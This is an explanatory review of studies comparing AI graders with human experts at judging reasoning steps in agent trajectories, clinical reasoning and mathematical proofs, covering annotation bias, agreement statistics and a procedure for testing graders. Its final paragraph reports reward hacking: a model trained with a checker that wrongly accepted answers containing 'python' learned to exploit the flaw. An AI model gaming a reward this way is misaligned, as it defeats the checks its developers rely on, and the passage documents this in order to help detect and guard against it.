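Two annotators, each with at least a degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models, labelled each trajectory independently. They agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. But they had seen official solutions and labels from three language models, which Fan and colleagues provided because pilot studies had shown that many steps were ambiguous. Some of their agreement may therefore come from following the same suggestions, whether or not those were right.

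To test for this, Fan and colleagues had a separate group relabel 100 trajectories without seeing the models' labels. The new labels matched the original ones on 84.1% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models' labels mostly made the work easier and introduced little bias. The final labels matched those of the three models on only 67% to 72% of steps, which supports their conclusion. Still, the drop of five points may understate the effect, because the original annotators had settled their labels by discussion, and such labels are usually easier to match than one person's.

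Fan and colleagues then tested 20 models as graders. The table shows how often some of them matched the final labels, and how often they identified the first wrong step or correctly reported that there was none:

| Grader | All steps | First error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, extended reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, extended reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
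| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 54.4% | 42.1% |

Gemini was 7.5 points below the agreement between the original annotators, but only 2.5 points below the group that worked without the models' labels. The second comparison is fairer because Gemini didn't have those labels either, although it covers only a tenth of the trajectories. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did worse than a grader that called every step correct, which would have matched about 63% of the labels, judging by the published shares.

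Graders had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often called correct. The boundaries are hard to draw. An agent that repeats a search with slightly different words could be exploring sensibly, wasting effort, or carrying out the exhaustive search that the task needs. Which of these it was may become clear only later, when the agent uses or ignores the results. But graders were prompted to judge each step by what was known at the time, so a grader that followed the prompt could reasonably disagree with an annotator who considered how the search turned out.

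Neutral steps make up only about 5% of the labels, though. Even if Gemini had misjudged all of them, more than two-thirds of its disagreements with the annotators would still be over steps the annotators had called correct or wrong.

### Experts checking a model's labels on scientific reasoning

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) studied agents working on problems such as identifying an unknown molecule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each part of the agents' work records with a category such as hypothesis, test, evidence or judgment. It then linked related parts, for example a result to the hypothesis it contradicted. Each label identifies the type of step the agent took, so a label can be correct even when the reasoning in that step is bad.

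Three experts reviewed 25 of the 626 records chosen for manual review. They agreed with the model 95.7% of the time and with one another 92.6% of the time, but the overall kappa among the experts was 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the model performs within the range of expert judgment. They attribute the low kappa to the rarity of one of the two verdicts, and such an imbalance does lower kappa.

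The experts almost certainly saw the model's labels first, although the paper doesn't say so. Their most common verdict was "correct", which makes sense only as a judgment of an existing label. The published percentages also imply that, for labels on individual moves, the first expert disagreed with the model on 39 of 543 and the second on 4 of 542. The two experts disagreed with each other on 43, the sum of those two numbers. Their kappa was −0.014, which is the value you get if both were accepting or rejecting the model's labels and never rejected the same one. If they had chosen the labels themselves, their choices would have been spread over several kinds of move, and 92% agreement would have given a much higher kappa.

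The 95.7% is therefore best read as the share of the model's labels that experts accepted. Experts who start from a draft may leave debatable labels unchanged, so they would probably have agreed with the model less often if they had labelled the same records from scratch.

The design of the comparison also explains why the model seems to agree with the experts better than they agree with one another. Suppose two reviewers each reject 4% of a model's labels, but never the same ones. Each agrees with the model 96% of the time, but they agree with each other only 92% of the time.

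The low kappa also reflects a real lack of agreement, because the first two experts shared no objections. The first and third agreed somewhat more. The third rejected only three labels on individual moves, and the first also rejected all three.

Reviewers who check existing labels can also easily miss links that Claude left out. This could affect one of the paper's main findings, that agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records. The method counts evidence as ignored if no link connects it to a later judgment or hypothesis, so if Claude overlooked such a link, an agent that had used its evidence would appear to have ignored it.

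A medical study may have a similar weakness. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), three physicians assessed 79 answers to questions about patient records. GPT-4o-mini matched their majority verdict on 96.2% of the answers (kappa 0.911), while the physicians agreed with one another much less often. But the physicians appear to have been shown the model's verdicts, which would favour the model, and comparing it with a majority favours it further. The study also covers whole answers, so it provides little evidence about agreement on individual steps.

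### Coherent reasoning and unnecessary steps

Questions about mental health often have no answer that anyone can check. For *MIRAMIND* (2026), Xiao, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 mini score models' reasoning on four qualities, each from 0 to 2. Two people, one of them a counsellor with over 3,000 hours of practice, independently scored 100 pieces of reasoning. The model's scores were compared with the two people's consensus on an earlier set of 70:

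| Quality | Two people | Model and consensus | Kappa, model and consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 85% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Informativeness | 86% | 85.7% | 0.48 |
| Sparing use of clinical terms | 92% | 74.3% | 0.43 |
| Step adequacy | 83% | 68.6% | 0.48 |

Step adequacy measures how concise the reasoning is. Reasoning gets 2 if every part is necessary, 1 if some of it could be shortened or merged, and 0 if much of it could be removed without affecting the conclusion. The model's weaker agreement on this quality resembles the disagreement over redundant steps in mathematics, and doesn't mean that the model overlooked false statements.

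Coherence is closer to validity, and the model matched the consensus on it every time, even though the two people often differed before discussing their scores. In one case, the reasoning repeated a speaker's description of a strong football performance as a bad game. One person thought this merely kept the speaker's point of view, while the other deducted a point for treating it as a fact, though both agreed that the conclusion was right. Discussion may have removed many small differences like this from the consensus. With only 70 examples, and different samples for the two comparisons, it is too early to conclude that the model judges coherence better than a person.

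### Recognising a planted flaw

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) made a more even comparison. They inserted flawed reasoning into models' responses on seven kinds of task, including mathematics, code and law, to see whether the models would follow it. OpenAI's o3 then judged whether each response explicitly identified the flaw. Eight graduate students made the same judgments on a sample. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.700 between two people and 0.703 between a person and o3.

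Each of these figures compares two individual judges, so o3 gets no advantage from a consensus. The students' task was fairly easy, though. They were given the right answer and the flawed reasoning, and had to decide whether another text identified the flaw. Finding an unknown error in a new solution is harder, and equal agreement on the students' task doesn't guarantee equal agreement on that one.

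The students agreed less when judging the quality of the planted flaws. In a separate check, pairs of students decided whether flawed reasoning was plausible, coherent and likely to lead a reader to a particular wrong answer. The two students in a pair gave the same verdict on 5 of 10 code examples, 7 of 10 mathematics examples and all 10 law examples. They approved every law example, so their agreement there doesn't show that they would agree on a bad one. Only 13 of the 20 verdicts on code examples were approvals, even though GPT-5 had already screened the examples.

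### How physicians and graders judge clinical steps

*MedPRMBench* gives the most detailed figures for medicine. For this benchmark, language models introduced 14 kinds of error into sound reasoning about medical questions. Examples include an invented finding, a missing safety check and an overly narrow list of possible diagnoses. Physicians then reviewed the results. The test set has 6,500 questions, each with one sound and one flawed chain of reasoning.

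A second physician independently labelled the steps in 1,000 of the candidate examples. The two physicians agreed on whether a step was wrong for 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 20 critics, with 75.4 on the benchmark's main measure, which is the average of the ordinary F1 scores for wrong steps and for valid steps. The physicians' agreement and kappa imply that one physician scored against another would get about 84 on this measure. The two scores come from different sets of steps, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that GPT-5.4 was still well below a physician.

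The labels may also favour the graders. When a physician corrected an example, *MedPRMBench* kept the correction only if at least two of three language models supported it. This rule removed 1,600 examples, over a tenth of the candidates. Some of the physicians may have been wrong, but the rule also removes cases in which a physician noticed something the models missed. This is a more serious problem for comparing physicians with models than the rule in *ProcessBench*, which discarded solutions on which its experts disagreed.

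Medical calculations have clearer standards. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) separately graded the choice of formula, the values taken from the patient's record, and the arithmetic. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% when only the final answer counted to 43.6% when each stage had to be right. Some of that drop comes from a stricter limit on rounding errors.

Experts and non-experts also checked 46 of the calculations. The model grader agreed with the experts more often than any two human annotators agreed with each other, except on the values taken from the record. This was not a very demanding standard, because the human annotators included non-experts. The grader also had reference formulas and values to compare with. The exception was the stage that depends most on interpreting facts outside the reasoning. For example, a grader has to notice if a solution uses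 yesterday's blood test or treats "trace" fluid in the abdomen as none.

In *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), a model judge had a kappa of 0.709 with a medical student on 355 steps of medical reasoning. That is close to the 0.69 between physicians in *MedPRMBench*. But the student was the only human judge, so the result doesn't show how well two people would have agreed on those steps.

### Which patterns from mathematics recur

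Some graders outside mathematics also accept too many wrong steps. In *AgentProcessBench*, both the best commercial grader and the best open one marked too many steps as correct, and the open one did so more often. Meditron3-8B, a medical model, caught only 9.7% of the wrong steps in *MedPRMBench*. Graders of agents also mark correct steps as wrong. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to "overthinking", where the grader applies a restriction that isn't in the task.

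Finding the first error is again harder than judging single steps, and it gets harder as trajectories get longer. On the longest quarter of the agents' trajectories, graders' accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points on single steps and by 11 to 22 points on the first error. Extended reasoning helped most graders, as it did in mathematics. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on agents' steps from 57.1% to 63.2%, but GPT-5.2's chat version did better than the version that reasons at length.

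Missing steps are hard to detect in medicine too. *MedPRMBench* trained a PRM on separate examples made in the same way, and it scored 86.6 overall. But it missed nearly half of the errors where a necessary earlier step was missing, and about a third of those involving safety checks. Including such errors in the training data helped, especially with safety checks, where the PRM caught 20 percentage points more of the errors.

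Expert labels also improve graders in these fields. Physicians' review of the training data raised the medical PRM's error detection rate by 6.6 percentage points and reduced its false alarms on sound reasoning from 5.6% to 2.1%. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of their agent trajectories, which raised its accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. Each task has five trajectories, so some of those 200 may involve tasks that were also in the training set.

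Skill at finding errors seems to transfer better from medicine to mathematics than the other way round. Without further training, the medical PRM beat six of nine mathematical PRMs on both ProcessBench and PRMBench. The mathematical PRMs missed most of the clinical errors. A plausible reason is that contradictions and wrong numbers occur in both fields, but a model can't learn from mathematical solutions which drugs are dangerous for which patients.

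None of these studies compares how a grader treats the same reasoning when it appears to come from a person and when it appears to come from a model. DeepSeek-V3.2 both produced and graded trajectories in *AgentProcessBench*, but Fan and colleagues report only its overall accuracy, so we can't tell whether it was a worse judge of its own work. The medical researchers also didn't show physicians one another's objections and ask whether they would change their verdicts, as Inglis and colleagues did with mathematicians. We therefore don't know how many of the physicians' disagreements come from overlooked errors and how many from different standards of care.

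## Settling disagreements and deciding whether a grader can replace an expert

When an AI grader and an expert disagree about a step, a second expert can often find out why by reading both reasons. The second expert should not know which reason came from the grader, because people can judge the same mathematics differently depending on who they think wrote it. A grader's objection is often longer and more polished than a person's, so someone should first edit the two reasons into a similar style and put them in random order.

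The second expert then decides which of three things happened. The cosine solution can illustrate them:

- Expert oversight: the first expert accepted step 2, and the grader correctly objected that cos θ does not equal cos(180° − θ).
- Grader oversight: the grader rejected step 1 because it subtracted 360 from 568 and got 218.
- A difference in standards: a step states that cos 208° = cos 152°, which is true, and only the grader wants a reason for it.

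It helps to ask the second expert separately whether the claim is correct and whether the solution justifies it well enough. Researchers can also show the objection to the first expert, as Inglis and colleagues did with mathematicians. If that expert changes their verdict, it suggests they had overlooked something.

Some disagreements don't fit any of these groups because the problem itself is faulty. *AutoVerifier* (2026), which covers final-answer checking, sorted 80 disagreements using separate categories for ambiguous reference answers and questions with several valid answers. The inspectors could see the benchmark's label and the model's verdict, so they weren't blind.

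*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) examined label errors in existing datasets. Two experts relabelled examples in random order without seeing the original label or the model's prediction, and then discussed their differences. Of the labels they changed in discussion, 69.3% went from finding no contradiction to finding one. This suggests that many of their disagreements arose because one expert had overlooked a contradiction.

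### Errors that graders found in published labels

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked at proofs that experts had given full marks but an AI grader had rejected. The grader checks each proof several times, first as a whole and then in smaller parts, and rejects it if any check finds an error. The proofs come from IMO-GradingBench. According to *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, the benchmark's labels are marks that experts gave while evaluating Google DeepMind's internal models.

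The researchers read up to 20 of these rejections for each of four models. They called an objection critical if it identified a serious error or gap that the experts had missed, minor if the flaw was easy to fix, and nonsense if the model had misunderstood something:

| Model used as grader | Critical | Minor | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
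| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

These groups roughly match oversights by the expert, differences in standards, and oversights by the grader. For the three stronger models, 27 of the 50 apparent false alarms were expert oversights and 8 were grader mistakes. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, nearly all were grader mistakes.

The results also give a rough idea of how many of the benchmark's labels are wrong. GPT-5-mini rejected 15% of the proofs with full marks. If half of those rejections were justified, about 7% of the proofs with full marks contain a serious error. The sample of 20 is small, so the true figure could be between about 4% and 11%.

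Huang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks are no longer reliable for the strongest models. That seems right for small differences between graders, but their review has two weaknesses. They don't say whether they hid the source of the objections, even though they were testing their own method, and they reviewed only cases in which the grader was stricter than the experts. This can correct false alarms but can't reveal errors that both the grader and the experts missed.

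Step labels contain mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. Some of these may reflect different standards rather than mistakes, because a negative label in PRM800K can mean that a step is unhelpful or hard to check.

### Seventeen disagreements between two AI graders

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of inspection to compare two AI graders in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*. They were studying the style of correct proofs and needed a cheap way to remove incorrect ones. They used gpt-oss-120B to check each solution's final answer and then whether its reasoning was complete. To test this filter, they also had GPT-5.4, a stronger model, judge 200 randomly chosen solutions.

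The cheaper grader and GPT-5.4 agreed on 183 solutions, and the researchers inspected the other 17 by hand. GPT-5.4 was right in 13 of these cases and the cheaper grader in 4. In 10 of its 13 mistakes, the cheaper grader accepted a solution that left out an important step. In two others, it rejected a valid proof for reusing an argument without spelling out the analogy. The last involved a confusingly worded geometry problem.

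This inspection raised the filter's estimated accuracy from 91.5% to 93.5%, because the filter was right in 4 cases that had been counted as errors. By the same count, GPT-5.4 was right on 196 of the 200 solutions, or 98%. The researchers kept the cheaper grader because using GPT-5.4 for the main benchmark would have cost about $4,800.

Both accuracy figures assume that the graders were right whenever they agreed. The researchers could have tested this by also checking a random sample of the 183 agreements. Even if they had checked 50 and found no mistakes, up to about 6% of the agreements could still have been wrong. That would add about 11 errors to each grader's total, nearly doubling the cheaper grader's.

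A second test shows the risk of treating the stronger model's verdicts as the truth. The two models judged whether 100 correct solutions had used a requested technique, and they disagreed on 14. Petrov and colleagues sided with the cheaper grader on 5 of the 14 because they thought GPT-5.4 had been too pedantic.

### What formal proof checking can settle

Proof assistants such as Lean can settle some disagreements. People or models write mathematics in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof of a disputed claim, the claim is true as formally stated, and if it accepts a counterexample, the claim is false. A counterexample would quickly refute step 2 of the cosine solution.

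Formal checking can't show whether the written solution gave enough justification. In the circular algebra proof from *QEDBENCH*, for example, the assumed claim is true, so someone could prove it in Lean, but the expert objected that the solution had not proved it. Failing to find a formal proof is also weak evidence against a claim, because the claim may be true but hard to formalise.

The formal statement may also differ in meaning from the informal one. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 graduate-level statements into Lean. Lean could process 87.2% of the translations, but only 57.7% were faithful to the original. So about a third of the translations that Lean could process had a different meaning from the original statement.

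The tool ProofPatch helps people notice such differences by making a small change to a formal statement, such as dropping a condition, and testing what happens. For example, one theorem states that n − m + m = n for natural numbers with m ≤ n. Without that condition, the tool finds the possible counterexample n = 0 and m = 1. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 + 1 equals 1, not 0. The reviewer learns that the condition is necessary and can check whether the informal statement includes it.

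Che and colleagues tested this kind of evidence on 1,527 formal statements that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. When only counterexamples and contradictory conditions counted, the tool flagged 47 statements, 45 of which were labelled unfaithful. The other two appear to be mislabelled, because both are false when n = 0. But the tool found only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements, depending on which evidence counts. Most of those it missed were true and consistent but didn't match the meaning of the informal text, so they can be found only by comparing the two.

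That comparison can depend on the standard used for the labels. *Fyan* (2026) describes a system that checks whether formal and informal statements match. Against the original labels for 300 statements, the system raised 39 false alarms, 18 of them on statements it had given a middle grade. After people rechecked all 300 labels, 10 false alarms remained. Under the new labels, a middle-grade statement was acceptable only if it met a rule from the system's own design, so some of the improvement probably came from adopting the system's standard.

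### A procedure for testing a grader

A developer who wants to know whether a grader can replace an expert could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the grader's prompt and the rule about gaps before anyone collects labels. Decide in advance how many missed errors and false alarms are acceptable.
2. Draw fresh solutions from the model whose work the grader will judge.
3. Have two experts label every solution independently, without seeing the grader's verdict. Give the experts and the grader the same reference material.
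4. Keep the solutions on which the experts disagree, and compare the grader with each expert separately.
5. Have another expert settle the disagreements blind, and include a random sample of cases in which everyone agreed.
6. Report missed errors and false alarms separately for each level of difficulty.
7. Check whether the grader and the experts object for the same reason.

Testing on fresh solutions matters because a grader's accuracy on one set of proofs may not carry over to another. OPC-R1-8B agreed with human judges on 83.8% of proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, but it matched only 71.5% of the verdicts on the 200 solutions that Petrov and colleagues used. They attribute the drop to harder problems and stronger models. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to OPC-R1-8B because they had inspected only the disagreements between the other two graders.

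The fourth step avoids a weakness of ProcessBench, from which Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions that their experts couldn't settle.

*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that follows much of this procedure. The problems came from university textbooks in six subjects. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, given a reference solution, reviewed each solution eight times, and the grader rejected the solution if any review found an error. The researchers fixed the prompts and the rule for combining the reviews before choosing 600 solutions for experts to label.

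The experts had doctorates in mathematics or comparable qualifications. They saw the same reference solution as the grader but not the grader's verdicts. A second expert independently labelled 180 of the 600 solutions, and a third settled disagreements and uncertain cases. The first two experts agreed on whether a solution was acceptable 89.4% of the time, while the grader matched the final labels 85.9% of the time.

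Fang and colleagues report that 8.7% of the solutions the grader accepted were wrong and that 18.1% of those it rejected were acceptable. These figures depend on how many flawed solutions there were, so they aren't the rates of missed errors and false alarms. Those rates follow from the published shares:

- The grader accepted 42.3% of solutions, and 8.7% of those were wrong. That is 3.7% of all solutions. About 51% of all solutions were wrong, so the grader missed about 7% of the errors.
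- It rejected the other 57.7%, and 18.1% of those were acceptable. That is 10.4% of all solutions, or about 21% of the acceptable ones.

The grader is therefore much more likely to reject a good solution than to accept a flawed one. Some of its apparent false alarms may be real errors that the experts overlooked, as in the review by Huang and colleagues. The third expert mainly settled disagreements between people, so nobody systematically compared the grader's objections with the experts' reasons.

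Even human experts agree less often on where a solution goes wrong than on whether it is wrong. When both experts rejected a solution, they placed the first error at the same step 52.8% of the time and within one step of each other 76.9% of the time. Developers who test whether a grader picks the same step as an expert should compare its agreement rate with these figures rather than with 100%.

The rule for matching a grader's reported errors to known errors also has to be chosen carefully. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested graders on research papers with known errors and compared two rules. The inclusive rule can count an error in a smaller result inside a theorem's proof as a match for an error in the theorem. The strict rule requires both errors to be at the same level of the proof. A language model did the matching under both rules, so an expert would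 ideally check a sample of its decisions.

### How many labels the test needs

Suppose experts find 100 invalid steps and the grader catches 80 of them. The usual 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n items is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

With p = 0.8 and n = 100, this is 80% ± 8 points, so the grader might catch as few as 72% of errors or as many as 88%. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points takes

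n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.03²,

or about 680 invalid steps. The number of valid steps doesn't affect this interval. If a tenth of all steps are invalid, the experts would have to read about 6,800 steps to find 680 invalid ones. At a quarter of an hour per step, as in Hard2Verify, that would take 1,700 hours, or 3,400 with two experts. To get the same precision for easy and hard problems separately, the developer would need 680 invalid steps from each.

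The formula also assumes that the grader's mistakes are independent, but a grader that misunderstands a problem may make the same mistake on several solutions to it. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker whose failures on eight attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. By the formula for a panel of graders with shared errors, those eight attempts count as only about 1.7 independent ones. If the 680 items came in groups of eight like this, they would count as only about 144 independent items, and the interval would widen to about ±6.5 points. Using many problems with one or two solutions each is usually better.

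Developers can save some labour by making uncertain cases a larger share of the ones they label. Fang and colleagues divided solutions into four groups by how many of the eight reviews had found no error, sampled the same number from each group, and weighted the results to match the full set. Solutions in which exactly one review found an error were 7.8% of the full set but a quarter of the sample. This gave the researchers a better estimate for a group in which one review decides the verdict.

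### The alternative annotator test

Researchers also use a statistical test to decide whether a model can stand in for a person. The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues, which leaves out one annotator at a time, needs at least three human annotators, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. It turns the comparison with each excluded person into a decision:

1. Calculate G, the share of items on which the grader matches the remaining annotators at least as well as the excluded person does, and H, the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both.
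2. The grader beats that person if G is significantly greater than H − ε, where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of using a model.
3. The grader passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests.

Calderon and colleagues recommend setting ε, the allowance made for the grader, at 0.2 when it would replace experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The allowance is largest for experts because their time costs the most. A grader can pass even if it is somewhat worse than the experts it would replace.

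When errors are rare, the allowance can let a useless grader pass. Suppose three experts label 100 steps perfectly and 10 of the steps are invalid. A grader that accepts every step matches the experts on the 90 valid ones, so G is 0.90 and H is 1.00. With ε at 0.2, G must be significantly above 0.80, and it is (t = 3.3). The grader passes the comparison with all three experts without finding a single error. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives more weight to rare labels. If the valid steps and the invalid steps each get half the total weight, G falls to 0.50 and the grader fails.

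The test also assumes that the annotators' collective verdict is close to the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that the grader that does best on their measure always gives the majority verdict. A grader that correctly finds an error most experts overlooked would therefore score lower for it. If only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest treating that expert's labels as correct and testing whether the grader or a group of non-experts matches them more closely.

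The original test requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the grader's, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, this replacement can increase disagreement by at most a tenth. For example, if people's chance-corrected agreement is 0.70, their disagreement is 0.30, so agreement with the grader included must stay above 0.67. The test requires statistical confidence that agreement is above this threshold, and about 100 items are often enough.

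This measure corrects for chance, so the grader that accepts everything would fail. In the example with three perfect experts, it would reduce agreement from 1 to about 0.46. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 varied datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 cases, or in 95 when each used its best prompt.

Neither test can detect errors that the grader shares with the annotators. Omar and colleagues designed theirs mainly for tasks in which human judgment defines the right label, but human judgment does not determine whether a reasoning step follows. Passing either test is therefore better evidence that a grader resembles the experts than that its verdicts are correct.

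### Weighing missed errors against false alarms

The verdict on a grader can also depend on what its mistakes cost. The grader tested by Fang and colleagues misses about 7% of errors and raises false alarms on about 21% of acceptable solutions. Compare it with an invented expert who makes each kind of mistake 10% of the time. The table also includes a more lenient version of the grader, which accepts a solution even if one of the eight reviews objects. Its rates come from the experts' verdicts on the solutions with one objection, 68.4% of which they accepted. Suppose each judges 500 flawed and 500 sound solutions:

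| Judge | Missed errors | False alarms | Cost if both count equally | Cost if a missed error counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader, any objection rejects | 36 | 105 | 141 | 285 |
| Grader, one objection allowed | 60 | 50 | 110 | 350 |
| Expert | 50 | 50 | 100 | 300 |

If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the expert is the best choice, followed by the lenient version of the grader and then the strict one. The strict grader overtakes the expert when a missed error is about four times as bad as a false alarm, and it is the best of the three when a missed error is five times as bad.

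The comparison also depends on the share of flawed solutions. If only 100 of the 1,000 solutions were flawed, the strict grader would miss about 7 errors and raise about 188 false alarms, while the expert would miss 10 and raise 90. Even if a missed error counted five times as much as a false alarm, the grader's weighted total would be 223 and the expert's 140.

In training, missed errors tend to do more harm than false alarms. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write code using rewards with random mistakes. When the missed-error and false-alarm rates added up to the same total, the model scored 16.0 if most of the mistakes were false alarms and 14.6 if most were missed errors. It scored 20.8 when the rewards had no mistakes.

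Missed errors do much more damage if the model can learn to cause them. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model trained with this checker got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with accurate rewards. Before choosing a cost ratio, a developer should read the errors the grader missed and look for a common feature that a model could learn to reproduce.
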